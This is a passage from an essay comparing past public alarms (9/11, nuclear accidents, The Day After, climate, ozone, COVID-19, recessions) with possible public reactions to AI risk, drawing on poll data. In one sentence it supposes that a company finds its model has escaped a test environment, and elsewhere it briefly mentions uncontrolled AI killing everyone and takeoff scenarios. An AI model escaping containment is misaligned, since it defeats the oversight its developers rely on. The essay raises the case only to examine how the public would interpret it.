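The answer depends on the cut-off. If only a rating of 10 counted, the share would rise 9 points, from about 10% to 19%. For a cut-off near the middle of the curve, the change in share is roughly 0.4 times the effect in standard deviations. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised the average by 0.28 on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation there was about 1, the headlines would move about 11 people in 100 across a cut-off near the middle. These are net figures, so more people may have changed their answers if some moved in the opposite direction.

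### Could AI have a lake?

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that gradual change can alarm people without a disaster, if it affects something that either happens or doesn't. A test score that rises by two points a month resembles the temperature graph, while trainee hiring at a local accountancy firm is more like the lake. The firm might take on trainees every year for decades, then only in some years, and then never. Data centres may work in a similar way, since demand for computing power grows smoothly but a council either approves or rejects each building.

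The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Everyone can agree on whether a lake has frozen, but people still dispute what it means that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lake graph also gives the impression of a sudden break because it covers 80 winters, while most AI milestones happen only once.

A frozen lake is also something people enjoyed and then lost, whereas a new AI ability may please them. To test how much the sense of loss mattered, Liu and colleagues showed 200 people the same yes-or-no data with either the usual labels or duller ones, "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". The duller labels weakened the reaction when the trend was unclear, but made little difference when it was obvious. So a clear enough AI trend might worry people even without an emotional loss, though the experiment did not include AI data.

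Participants also took in 80 years of data in about two minutes. People who live through a change see it one year at a time and can adjust to each new normal, as many chatbot users seem to have done. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, Liu and colleagues measured how large people thought the effect was and left what people do about it for later research.

The biggest difference is in what people already believe about the trend. Participants were rating the damage from climate change, a danger most of them had heard about for years. With AI, people mostly disagree about where the trend leads. Someone can accept that AI has suddenly become far more capable and still expect people to keep it under control.

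## Past alarms: nuclear accidents, terrorism, climate and early COVID-19

Experiments on worry take minutes, but real public alarm lasts for months or years, during which the danger itself may grow or recede. For a few past alarms, pollsters asked about the danger before the public became alarmed and kept asking long afterwards. The patterns differ from one alarm to another, so together these polls are a better guide to AI than any single case.

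### The attacks of 11 September

In a Gallup survey that ended on 10 September 2001, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem. The next day hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, and a month later 46% named it. The table compares answers to that question with the share of Americans who worried about becoming a victim of terrorism. Most of the figures come from Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) and *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026).

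| Date | Named terrorism as the top problem | Very or somewhat worried about becoming a victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | – | 24% |
| 7–10 September 2001 | under 0.5% | – |
| Night of 11 September 2001 | – | 58% |
| October 2001 | 46% | – |
| November 2001 | 37% | 35% |
| September 2002 | 19% | – |
| September 2006 | 11% | 45% |
| August 2010 | 1% | – |
| August 2026 | under 1% | 37% |

The salience of terrorism fell quickly at first and then slowly. Its half-life was under nine months between October 2001 and September 2002, but about five years during the four years that followed. (If a share drops from a to b in t months, its half-life is t × ln 2 ÷ ln(a ÷ b).) By the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks, the economy had replaced terrorism at the top of the list of public concerns.

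Personal worry, by contrast, fell by 23 points in less than three months, despite a brief rise in early October that Gallup attributed to the first anthrax cases. It has stayed above the 2000 level ever since, and 37% of Americans still worry today, though GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) notes that hardly anyone now names terrorism as the top problem. The attacks may not fully explain why worry has stayed above the 2000 level, because that level was unusually low. In 1995, after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, 42% had been worried.

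Terrorism still mattered to people when pollsters asked about it directly. In 2010, 1% named it unprompted, but 75% called it extremely or very important to their vote. The results for AI were similar in the autumn of 2026, when 1% named it unprompted and 44% called it very important. So an issue can rank low in the open-ended question whether or not it has already led to a crisis.

Downs's attention cycle fits the rise and the long decline, but he expected attention to settle above its old level, and attention to terrorism returned almost to zero. Gallup attributes the decline to the lack of another comparable attack and to the economy crowding out other issues. If security measures helped to prevent another attack, people were partly right to stop thinking about terrorism. They could also become alarmed again quickly. In January 2010, after a man failed to blow up an airliner bound for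 Detroit, mentions of terrorism rose to 8%.

The policies adopted after the September 11 attacks lasted longer than the public's attention to terrorism. When American forces invaded Afghanistan in October 2001, 92% of Americans approved, and trust in government was at its highest level in three decades. A disaster caused by AI might likewise give a government about a year in which the public would support almost anything it proposed. People who want AI companies to slow down would benefit only if the government agreed with them.

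### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released a little radiation and killed nobody. Seven years later, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in the worst nuclear accident until then. In 1976, and again after each accident, Gallup asked Americans whether they would be against a nuclear plant in their area.

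| Date | Against a plant in their area |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | 45% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 60% |
| June 1986, after Chernobyl | 73% |
| March 2001 | 63% |
| March 2007 | 59% |
| March 2026 | 53% |

Most of the first rise in opposition to a local nuclear plant probably happened before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the first three rows don't show that each accident turned about one American in seven against having one. The first two surveys were nearly three years apart, and Harris asked a similar question between them, in October 1978, five months before the accident. It found 56% opposed to a plant in their community and 35% in favour. Shortly after the accident, a CBS News and *New York Times* poll repeated the Harris question and found almost no change, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of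 more than forty polls.

Support for nuclear power in general did fall after the accident. Before it, Americans who favoured building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points in the Harris poll. Just afterwards, the lead was 1 point. It recovered to 19 points by August, then disappeared in the autumn, when a presidential commission's report on the accident reopened the debate, although there had been no second accident. By January 1980, nine months after the accident, the lead was 12 points, so support had regained about half of the lost ground.

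Although 41% of Americans said the accident had deeply disturbed them, the share who considered nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, to 30%. Resources suggests that people who already distrusted nuclear power could see a catastrophe that luck had prevented, while people who trusted it could see emergency systems that worked. Many AI incidents are ambiguous in the same way. If a company discovers that its model has escaped a test environment and then shuts it down, people who distrust AI and people who trust it can both cite the episode as evidence for their view.

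Poll answers depended more on how pollsters described safety than on the accident. Across twelve questions about building more plants, opposition varied by as much as 40 points depending on how strong a promise of safety the question included. Between 67% and 75% of respondents supported a pause until the safety questions were answered, but no more than a fifth wanted to close every plant permanently. Polls on AI have found the same preference for slowing down over stopping.

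The effect of Chernobyl is harder to establish, and Rosa has given two different accounts of it. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001), Rosa described a public that supported nuclear power until Three Mile Island, was ambivalent afterwards and became firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. But in Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and Chernobyl made little difference.

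The Gallup surveys can't rule out the second account, because they show a 13-point rise between 1979 and 1986 but not when in that period it happened. If fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power stations, people were reacting to the word "nuclear" as much as to any accident. Anger about data centres or chatbots could spread to advanced AI in the same way, though so far it mostly hasn't.

Rosa notes that the last order for a new American reactor was placed in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident therefore did not end new orders, although people often assume it did.

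Opposition to a local nuclear plant has faded slowly, falling by 20 points in the forty years since Chernobyl, and part of that may reflect a change in the question. General support for nuclear energy has fluctuated. It fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, which Gallup attributed mainly to cheap oil and gas. Gallup (2019) found the country evenly split, 49% to 49%, and support was back at 61% by March 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Even among people who want more emphasis on nuclear energy, 29% don't favour a plant near their own home, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

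### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and the people in Kansas and Missouri who survive it. About 100 million people watched. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how both sides of the nuclear weapons debate expected the film to change the country. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons held viewing parties and trained their members to give interviews. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". Some psychiatrists advised against watching alone, and doctors kept the following day free.

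The telephone helplines stayed mostly quiet. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey that reached 510 people before the broadcast that evening and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze didn't change, and neither did views on how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be. Samples of that size could have missed a change of less than about 6 points, but the campaigners had hoped for a much larger one. The one clear shift favoured President Reagan, whose policies the film's supporters disliked. The share who refused to name either Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%.

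*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed dozens of other studies of the film. Study after study found no effect on what people wanted the government to do. The film did make people think about nuclear war more, picture the aftermath as bleaker and feel less keen to survive it. The extra thinking faded after several weeks. It also occurred among people who hadn't watched, so the publicity probably contributed as much to it as the film did.

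*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) found larger effects because its survey covered more than policy. The same people were surveyed two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They felt gloomier and less able to help prevent a war, yet they were more likely to say they would take part in activities against nuclear war. The finding about powerlessness is less certain, because other studies in Fiske's review found no change in it. Non-viewers changed too, so the study had no comparison group unaffected by the publicity.

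The film may have had little scope to change opinion on policy, because about 77% of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze. It also didn't discuss policy or suggest anything viewers could do. Similarly, most people now want slower AI development or more regulation, so many viewers of a powerful film about AI would already support the policies it might encourage.

Fiske reports that most Americans in those years expected to die if a nuclear war came, but they seldom thought about it and did almost nothing about it. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three, on average. The small minority who wrote to Congress or gave money held only slightly stronger opinions than everyone else. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and in believing that citizens could prevent it.

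If people who expect AI to cause extinction lack that second belief, a more frightening warning would do little to make them act and might make them feel more helpless.

### Weather, politicians and the climate

Climate change has had disasters, films and decades of scientific warnings, so researchers can compare how much each has influenced the public. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins did this for the United States in their 2012 paper *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010.

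The method uses the relative change within each question, because pollsters ask different questions and their percentages can't simply be averaged. If one pollster's figure rises from 40% to 44% and another's from 60% to 63%, the relative increases are 10% and 5%, and the index rises by something in between.

Extreme weather had no measurable effect on national concern about climate change, and publishing scientific information had very little. Media coverage affected concern, but the coverage itself depended largely on the economy and on what politicians were doing. Politicians' cues were among the strongest influences. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress spoke in favour of action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental measures.

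Nine years contain only 36 quarters, which makes it hard to separate causes that move together. A flood may also frighten people in one county without noticeably changing a national average. Politicians watch the polls, so some of the influence may run from voters to Congress. Still, the finding fits the partisan split in Americans' concern about AI, an issue on which the president and leading Democrats have taken different sides.

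Weather may have so little effect partly because people quickly forget what used to be normal. For their 2019 paper *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues used more than two billion Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016 to compare how often people in each American county wrote about the weather with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year. People posted more about unusual temperatures at first, but stopped remarking on them after a few years of similar weather. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

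People had stopped finding the weather worth talking about, but they had not adapted to it. The mood of their posts still worsened in extreme temperatures, even when they no longer mentioned the weather.

A steady trend may never cause alarm if people keep comparing the present with the recent past. If temperatures rise by g degrees a year and people compare today's weather with that of L years ago, they notice a change of g × L degrees, however long the warming has lasted. At 0.03 degrees a year and a lag of five years, that is 0.15 degrees, even after a century, when the total rise is 3 degrees.

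If people compare AI with what it could do a year or two ago, steady progress should likewise seem unremarkable every year, however far AI has come. Only faster progress would widen the gap between current AI and the AI they compare it with. Progress has been speeding up in some fields, especially mathematics, but most people don't follow mathematics.

### Ozone: action before mass harm

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Although nobody had yet observed this ozone loss or fallen ill from it, many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and in 1975 the household goods company S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs. After a National Academy of Sciences report on CFCs, the United States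 banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

Several things made people concerned even without a disaster. The predicted harm was skin cancer, which people already knew and feared. They had the product at home and could stop using it the same day, switching to a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray that cost no more. Participants in the studies of *The Day After* had nothing comparable they could do about nuclear war.

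The first wave of concern about the ozone layer didn't produce a worldwide agreement. In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The "ozone hole" was nearly one of Birkland's focusing events, but it had no identifiable victims. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole. By then DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, expected to be able to sell substitutes.

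The ozone hole is the most hopeful of these cases for AI, but the resemblance is limited. A few companies made CFCs, which were a small part of their business, and consumers lost almost nothing by giving them up. The largest AI companies have staked their businesses on AI, and more than a billion people use it. The closest AI equivalent to the ozone hole would be a measurement that frightened experts and that nobody could explain away, but people have disputed every AI result so far.

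### How Americans came to fear COVID-19

People who expect alarm about AI to arrive suddenly most often cite early COVID-19 as an example. American polls do show a rapid change in concern, though no single poll question covers all of it.

| Survey dates, 2020 | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3–16 February | Gallup | 36% worried about being exposed to the virus |
| 2–13 March | Gallup | 60% worried about being exposed |
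| 10–16 March | Pew Research Center | 47% saw a major threat to the health of the US population |
| 19–24 March | Pew Research Center | 66% saw a major threat |
| 1–14 April | Gallup | 45% named the virus as the country's top problem, up from 13% in March |

For most of February the virus was foreign news. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe, and share prices fell heavily that week. Officials announced the first American death on 29 February. Italy locked down nationwide on 9 March. On 11 March the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, President Trump restricted travel from Europe, the actor Tom Hanks said he had caught the virus, and the National Basketball Association suspended its season. Schools, offices and restaurants closed over the following days. Pew's figure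 rose by 19 points in about a week.

The United States had recorded fewer than 50 deaths by 11 March, so most of the change came before Americans were dying in large numbers. But more than 800 people had died in Italy, and viewers had seen its crowded hospitals, so the alarm still followed a disaster, though in another country.

Two theories explain the role of the closures. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by letting everyone know that everyone else is taking the danger seriously, and a cancelled basketball season did this for the virus. Grace's explanation is that buildings empty because people in authority leave others little choice, and the closures also came from people in authority. So many things happened on 11 March that polls cannot show which of them mattered.

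The rise was also less uniform than the table suggests. In a Marist poll on 13 and 14 March, 56% of Americans called the virus a real threat, down from 66% in February. The share fell from 72% to 40% among Republicans and rose from 70% to 76% among Democrats. The president had been playing the virus down for weeks. People could be more afraid of catching it than in February and also more inclined to say that the press was exaggerating, so a pollster who asked only one of these questions would have misjudged the trend in opinion.

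### Does COVID-19 predict the reaction to AI?

In the first months of the pandemic, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made the case for comparing it to a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years rather than overnight (Krakovna, 2020, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*). In the definition Krakovna uses, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Many people find a slow takeoff reassuring because it leaves time to learn from smaller problems, act on warning signs and agree that the danger is real.

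Krakovna argues that COVID-19 gave institutions the chance to learn from an earlier outbreak, act on a warning and reach consensus in time, and that most of them wasted it. Governments had dealt with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but the lessons from it didn't carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice from China and mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment. Well into March, commentators were still comparing the virus to flu, and acting early was seen as hysterical rather than prudent. Krakovna expects the same to happen with AI, and no consensus to form until it is too late.

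One reader objected in the comments that the effects of AI will be much easier to see than those of early COVID-19. In early 2020, establishing that the virus was worse than flu took careful analysis, and most people knew nobody who had it. In a slow takeoff, AI would be doing a large share of the world's work before it became dangerous, and people would notice it as they notice cars. On this view, the pandemic looks more like a fast takeoff, in which something irrelevant to most people's lives becomes overwhelming within weeks.

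The objection is right about visibility, but people can see AI everywhere without fearing what comes next. Someone with a helpful robot in the kitchen may take its good behaviour as proof that the people who worried about AI were wrong. Regular users of AI are less pessimistic about it than other people, so the evidence so far supports this reply.

Another commenter pointed out that most institutions did act within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a danger that takes years to develop. The same commenter recognised a weakness in this argument, which is that AI may never produce the moment of crisis that made governments hurry. A slow takeoff might not bring school closures or daily death counts, as March 2020 did.

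A later comment on Krakovna's post, written after Omicron appeared at the end of 2021, is more mixed. Britain delayed a lockdown so as not to "cancel Christmas", although officials knew that early lockdowns work better, and several countries banned travel when Omicron was already spreading there. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Practice seems to help with repeats of the same danger, which suggests that minor AI accidents could prepare institutions for similar accidents, but perhaps not for new kinds.

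In 2022, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* revisited the comparison between COVID-19 and AI, after most of the pandemic had passed. It argues that crises usually end near the middle of the range of outcomes, so people should expect neither a ban on AGI nor extinction. It predicts that people will keep AGI even if millions die, because AGI, unlike the virus, also brings benefits. It also predicts that misinformation and party politics will dominate discussion of AI as soon as the subject matters in elections.

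The prediction about politics has been fairly accurate, since Americans' concern about AI now divides by party. The argument from middling outcomes is much weaker. A commenter replied that it assumes what is in dispute. If uncontrolled AI would kill everyone in 97% of possible futures, then the middle outcome is that everyone dies. The pandemic can't resolve this dispute, because the virus killed only a small share of the people it infected, which limited the harm a confused response could do.

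COVID-19 suggests that public concern can rise by about 20 points in a week or so when a danger disrupts almost everyone's life at once and institutions visibly change what they do. It gives little reason to expect such a jump from news about AI alone. The effect of a warning can also depend heavily on what happens next, since few people would remember Messonnier's if the outbreak had then stopped.

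### The alarms nobody remembers

People choose historical parallels from the alarms they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that caught on. This makes dramatic events look more powerful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts raise 100 alarms. A dramatic event follows 20 of them, and 8 of those catch on with the public. Of the 80 without an event, 2 catch on. Someone who looks only at the 10 that caught on will find that 8 had a dramatic event, and may not realize that 12 other alarms had one and failed to catch on.

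In this example, a dramatic event raises the chance of widespread concern from 2.5% to 40%, but 12 of the 20 events produced no such concern. A historian who studies only the 10 famous alarms will find a dramatic event behind 8 of them and may conclude that an event is nearly enough to cause widespread concern. The historian can't calculate either percentage from those cases alone.

Polling adds to the bias because pollsters tend to start asking about a danger only once it is in the news. Few alarms therefore have good figures from before and after, and those that do are unusual. *The Day After* is a rare case of an alarm that failed to raise public concern but has excellent data, which exist only because so many researchers expected the film to raise it.

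Another difficulty is that an alarm can look foolish when it leads to successful prevention. In 1976 a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people within months. The epidemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysis, and the programme became an embarrassment. Officials had acted on expert advice before mass harm occurred, much as others did over spray cans two years later.

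## Economic shocks: what the 2008 and COVID-19 downturns did to other worries

Warnings about AI compete for attention with whatever else people fear at the time. During the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 COVID-19 recession, that included the economy. Pollsters were already tracking worry about climate change when both downturns began, so researchers can check whether economic hardship makes people worry less about a distant danger. A recession caused by AI would raise a further problem, because people who lose their jobs often blame the wrong cause.

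### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so someone who becomes more afraid of one threat becomes less afraid of others. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from a finite pool of attention, in which people who think more about one threat think less about others. The difference matters for AI because someone who only stops following AI news during a recession can return to it later still worried, but someone who has stopped worrying would have to be persuaded again.

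Taken strictly, the hypothesis implies that worries about different threats are negatively correlated. Suppose everyone has the same total amount of worry and divides it among k threats, each worry has the same variance, σ², and every pair of worries has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the total is then zero, so kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = 0. That gives ρ = −1 ÷ (k − 1), or about −0.14 for eight worries. In the American survey that asked about eight possible outcomes of AI, the average correlation was about +0.46.

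But some people worry far more than others, which can hide a finite pool of worry. Suppose an anxious person has 20 units of worry and a calm person has 6, and each splits them evenly between the rent and AI. The anxious person worries more about both. Yet if either loses a job, their worry about the rent can grow only if their worry about AI shrinks. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers have to follow the same people through a shock.

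This weakens two apparent refutations. Cardiff University's *In the UK, concern about climate change grows* (2022) describes a survey of 1,087 adults in the autumn of 2022, when British prices were rising fast. The people who worried most about the cost of living also worried more about climate change. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 2,014 Ukrainians in 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change within three years, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. People in between did not differ reliably from the least affected.

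Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that living through one disaster makes people more alert to others. They may be right, but they had no interviews from before the war, and anxious people may simply give higher answers to both questions.

### Climate concern after 2008

Between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of Americans who told Pew there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% to 57%. Over the same months, the unemployment rate rose from 5% to 10%.

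In a 2011 paper on what they called the chilling effect of recession, the economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen compared places to look for a connection between unemployment and concern about the environment. When unemployment rose in a state, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". They were also less likely to tell pollsters that global warming was happening or to support policies to limit it. In California, when a county's unemployment rose, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue. A national event, such as a president's speech, reaches all places at once, so it can't easily explain why opinion fell further in some than in others.

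In 2012, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal analysed more than thirty years of American polls and some European ones. They argued that belief in climate change had fallen too suddenly for party politics, media coverage or the weather to explain, and that economic insecurity fitted the timing best. They expected belief to recover only once the job market did. Later polls only partly support this. By October 2012, Pew's figure had regained 10 of the 14 points it had lost, reaching 67%, while unemployment was still close to 8%, less than halfway back to where it had started.

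Party politics can't be the full explanation either. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to deny climate change if they were exposed to economic risk.

Studies that follow individuals through the recession mostly do not find that it reduced their concern about climate change. Researchers interviewed 1,043 Americans in 2008 and again in 2011, and matched their answers to local figures on jobs and house prices. They found little sign that people believed less in climate change, or gave it a lower priority, when their own finances or local economy got worse. Belief fell along with changes in political cues, which matches Brulle and colleagues' findings from their index of American concern.

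But this design compares people whom the recession hit hard with people it barely touched, so it can't detect a drop in concern that both groups shared. If gloomy news had lowered everyone's concern by ten points, the comparison would show no effect. Such a drop is plausible, because people judge the economy partly by the news. It is also very hard to separate from the effects of other national events in those years, including a bitter fight in Congress over a climate bill. The recession probably reduced concern about climate change, but no estimate of how much deserves much confidence.

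### Two British studies of the pandemic

COVID-19 was a better test than the financial crisis because it arrived suddenly, had nothing to do with climate policy, and damaged the economy much faster. Two studies followed British people through the first lockdown and reached conclusions that seem contradictory.

In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by people rose very slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose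 COVID-19, even after three months of fairly strict lockdown.

Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, compared answers from November 2019 and June 2020 in the British Election Study, a large online panel. The share who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. On a scale from 0 (economic growth comes first) to 10 (the environment comes first), the average answer moved about a quarter of a point towards the economy.

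These results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. The one decline Evensen and colleagues found was 0.09 standard deviations. The shift on the ten-point scale was about 0.10 standard deviations (0.255 ÷ 2.5), if answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5. The Election Study had around 30,000 answers in each round, enough to detect even a tiny change, so a statistically significant decline there can still be very small.

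The questions also differed. Evensen and colleagues measured concern, while Beiser-McGrath used questions that made people prioritize one thing over another. In June 2020, a person could have named the pandemic instead of climate change as the top issue without worrying any less about climate change.

Timing may account for the rest. Evensen and colleagues ran their first survey in the second week of April 2019, days before the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion began blocking roads in central London. A year of protests and wildfires followed. If concern rose during 2019 and fell back in the pandemic, a study that started in April would find almost no change, and one that started in November would find a decline.

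Beiser-McGrath also looked at whose priorities had shifted towards the economy. The shift was large among people who had begun to expect trouble paying their bills during the pandemic. People who were out of work both before and after instead put the environment higher. Beiser-McGrath compares this to loss aversion, where people react more to the prospect of losing what they have than to being badly off already. The unemployed groups were small, so the pattern is uncertain. But if it holds, a downturn would most readily distract salaried people with something to lose, whose office work AI can now do.

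### Attention falls further than worry

In Britain, the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, while people's answers about how serious climate change was hardly changed. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports the same effect from day to day between 2019 and 2021, with fewer tweets about climate change when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths. This happened even though, in 2020 and 2021, Twitter had more daily users and American wildfires burned a larger area.

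Sisco and colleagues found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* reported a small decrease in climate worry in a panel of 7,998 Norwegians surveyed from January 2020 to January 2021. Błaszczyk and Dyczek reported that climate concern rose in several other European countries.

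American figures allow a rougher check across several issues. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) gives the percentage of adults who called each of these issues "a very big problem" for the country.

| | Sept 2019 | June 2020 | April 2021 | May 2022 | Feb 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | – | 50 | 41 | 23 | 25 | 36 |
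| Cost of health care | 66 | 57 | 56 | 55 | 67 | 73 |
| Federal budget deficit | 53 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 57 | 64 |
| Climate change | 48 | 40 | 40 | 42 | 41 | 39 |
| Illegal immigration | 43 | 28 | 48 | 38 | 48 | 38 |
| Inflation | – | – | – | 70 | 63 | 66 |

The first two columns seem to show a finite pool of worry. By June 2020, when half the country called unemployment a very big problem, concern about each of the four other issues with an earlier reading had fallen by 6 to 15 points. Some of these falls had other causes (far fewer people were crossing the border that spring, for instance), but concern about four unrelated problems is unlikely to have fallen at once by coincidence.

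The later columns don't fit the idea of a finite pool of worry so well. Concern about unemployment fell by 18 points between April 2021 and May 2022, which should have left room for other worries, yet concern about health care, the deficit and climate change moved by no more than 2 points. Inflation may have filled the gap, since 70% called it a very big problem by then. But between February 2025 and April 2026, concerns about unemployment, health care, the deficit and inflation all rose, so the total amount of worry isn't tightly fixed.

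Prolonged economic hardship may reduce concern about other issues more than a short shock does. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, compared surveys from 2020 and 2024 in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, and found that worries about security and the cost of living had pushed climate change slightly down people's lists of concerns. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* reports larger falls in climate concern since 2022, of between 6.5 and 10 points, in France, Denmark, Britain, Spain and Germany. In the United States, *Understanding Climate Change Saliency Amidst Economic Hardship* (2025) found that people who had experienced more kinds of financial hardship in the past year were less likely to treat climate change as a leading issue. War in Europe and political opposition to climate laws could also have contributed to the European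 declines.

Concern about AI may be easier to displace than concern about climate change was. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many British people's pool of worry after years of familiarity. Few people have thought about advanced AI for that long, and many in the Annenberg panel changed their answers about it within four months, even without a recession.

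### How quickly fear about jobs passes

The unemployment row shows how quickly economic worry can rise and fall. Fear about jobs fell by more than half in less than two years, after the worst spike in unemployment since the 1930s. When 50% of Americans called unemployment a very big problem in June 2020, the unemployment rate was about 11%, down from nearly 15% in April. It fell to about 6% by April 2021 and under 4% by May 2022.

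Two features of that recession made this possible, and the first was government aid. In March 2020 Congress sent most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July, and lent businesses money that they didn't have to repay if they kept paying their staff. Two more rounds of payments followed. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that, with the extra $600, about three quarters of eligible unemployed workers received more in benefits than their old jobs had paid. The Census Bureau's broader poverty rate, which counts this kind of aid as income, fell from about 12% in 2019 to about 8% in 2021.

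The other was rehiring. In April 2020, about 18 million of the 23 million unemployed were on temporary layoff, meaning they expected to return to their employers, and a great many did. A waiter whose restaurant closed in March might have been serving outdoors by June.

Any account of what people learned from this is mostly guesswork. Some may have concluded that the government will step in when millions of people lose their jobs at once, and that the jobs will come back. That would make a wave of layoffs less frightening at first. But an accounting firm that replaces its junior staff with software has no reason to call them back, so the lesson could be badly wrong for layoffs caused by AI. Others may mainly remember the price rises that followed, and would be slower to support large government payments a second time.

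Part of the recent rise in concern about jobs is also partisan. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share calling unemployment a very big problem rose by 18 points among Democrats and by 4 among Republicans. A steady total can hide such partisan shifts. When Pew Research Center asked about people who want to work being unable to find jobs in September 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 42% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats were very concerned. Hardly any of these people can have gained or lost a job because of the election, yet by the following April, under a Republican president, the figures were 28% and 54%, while the total had moved by one point.

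### What losing a job does to a person's politics

Margalit (2013), in *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, followed a national sample of Americans for four years, starting before the financial crisis. People who lost a job became more supportive of welfare spending. The change was larger among Republicans, which narrowed the gap between left and right, but this effect faded soon after people found new work. Margalit also reports that support for welfare spending in the country as a whole fell during those four years.

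A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose one person in ten loses a job and becomes 20 points more likely to support welfare spending. That raises national support by 2 points (0.1 × 20). If the other nine become 3 points less likely to support it, perhaps because they worry about the deficit, that lowers national support by 2.7 points (0.9 × 3), for a net drop of 0.7 points.

The pandemic produced a broader reaction in Germany. *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (2024) found that support for protecting the unemployed rose generally as the pandemic began, and that losing a job raised it significantly further. Germany used public money to keep many workers on the payroll at reduced hours, so relatively few lost their jobs. If a government responded to AI in the same way, it might prevent much of the hardship and therefore much of the political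 reaction.

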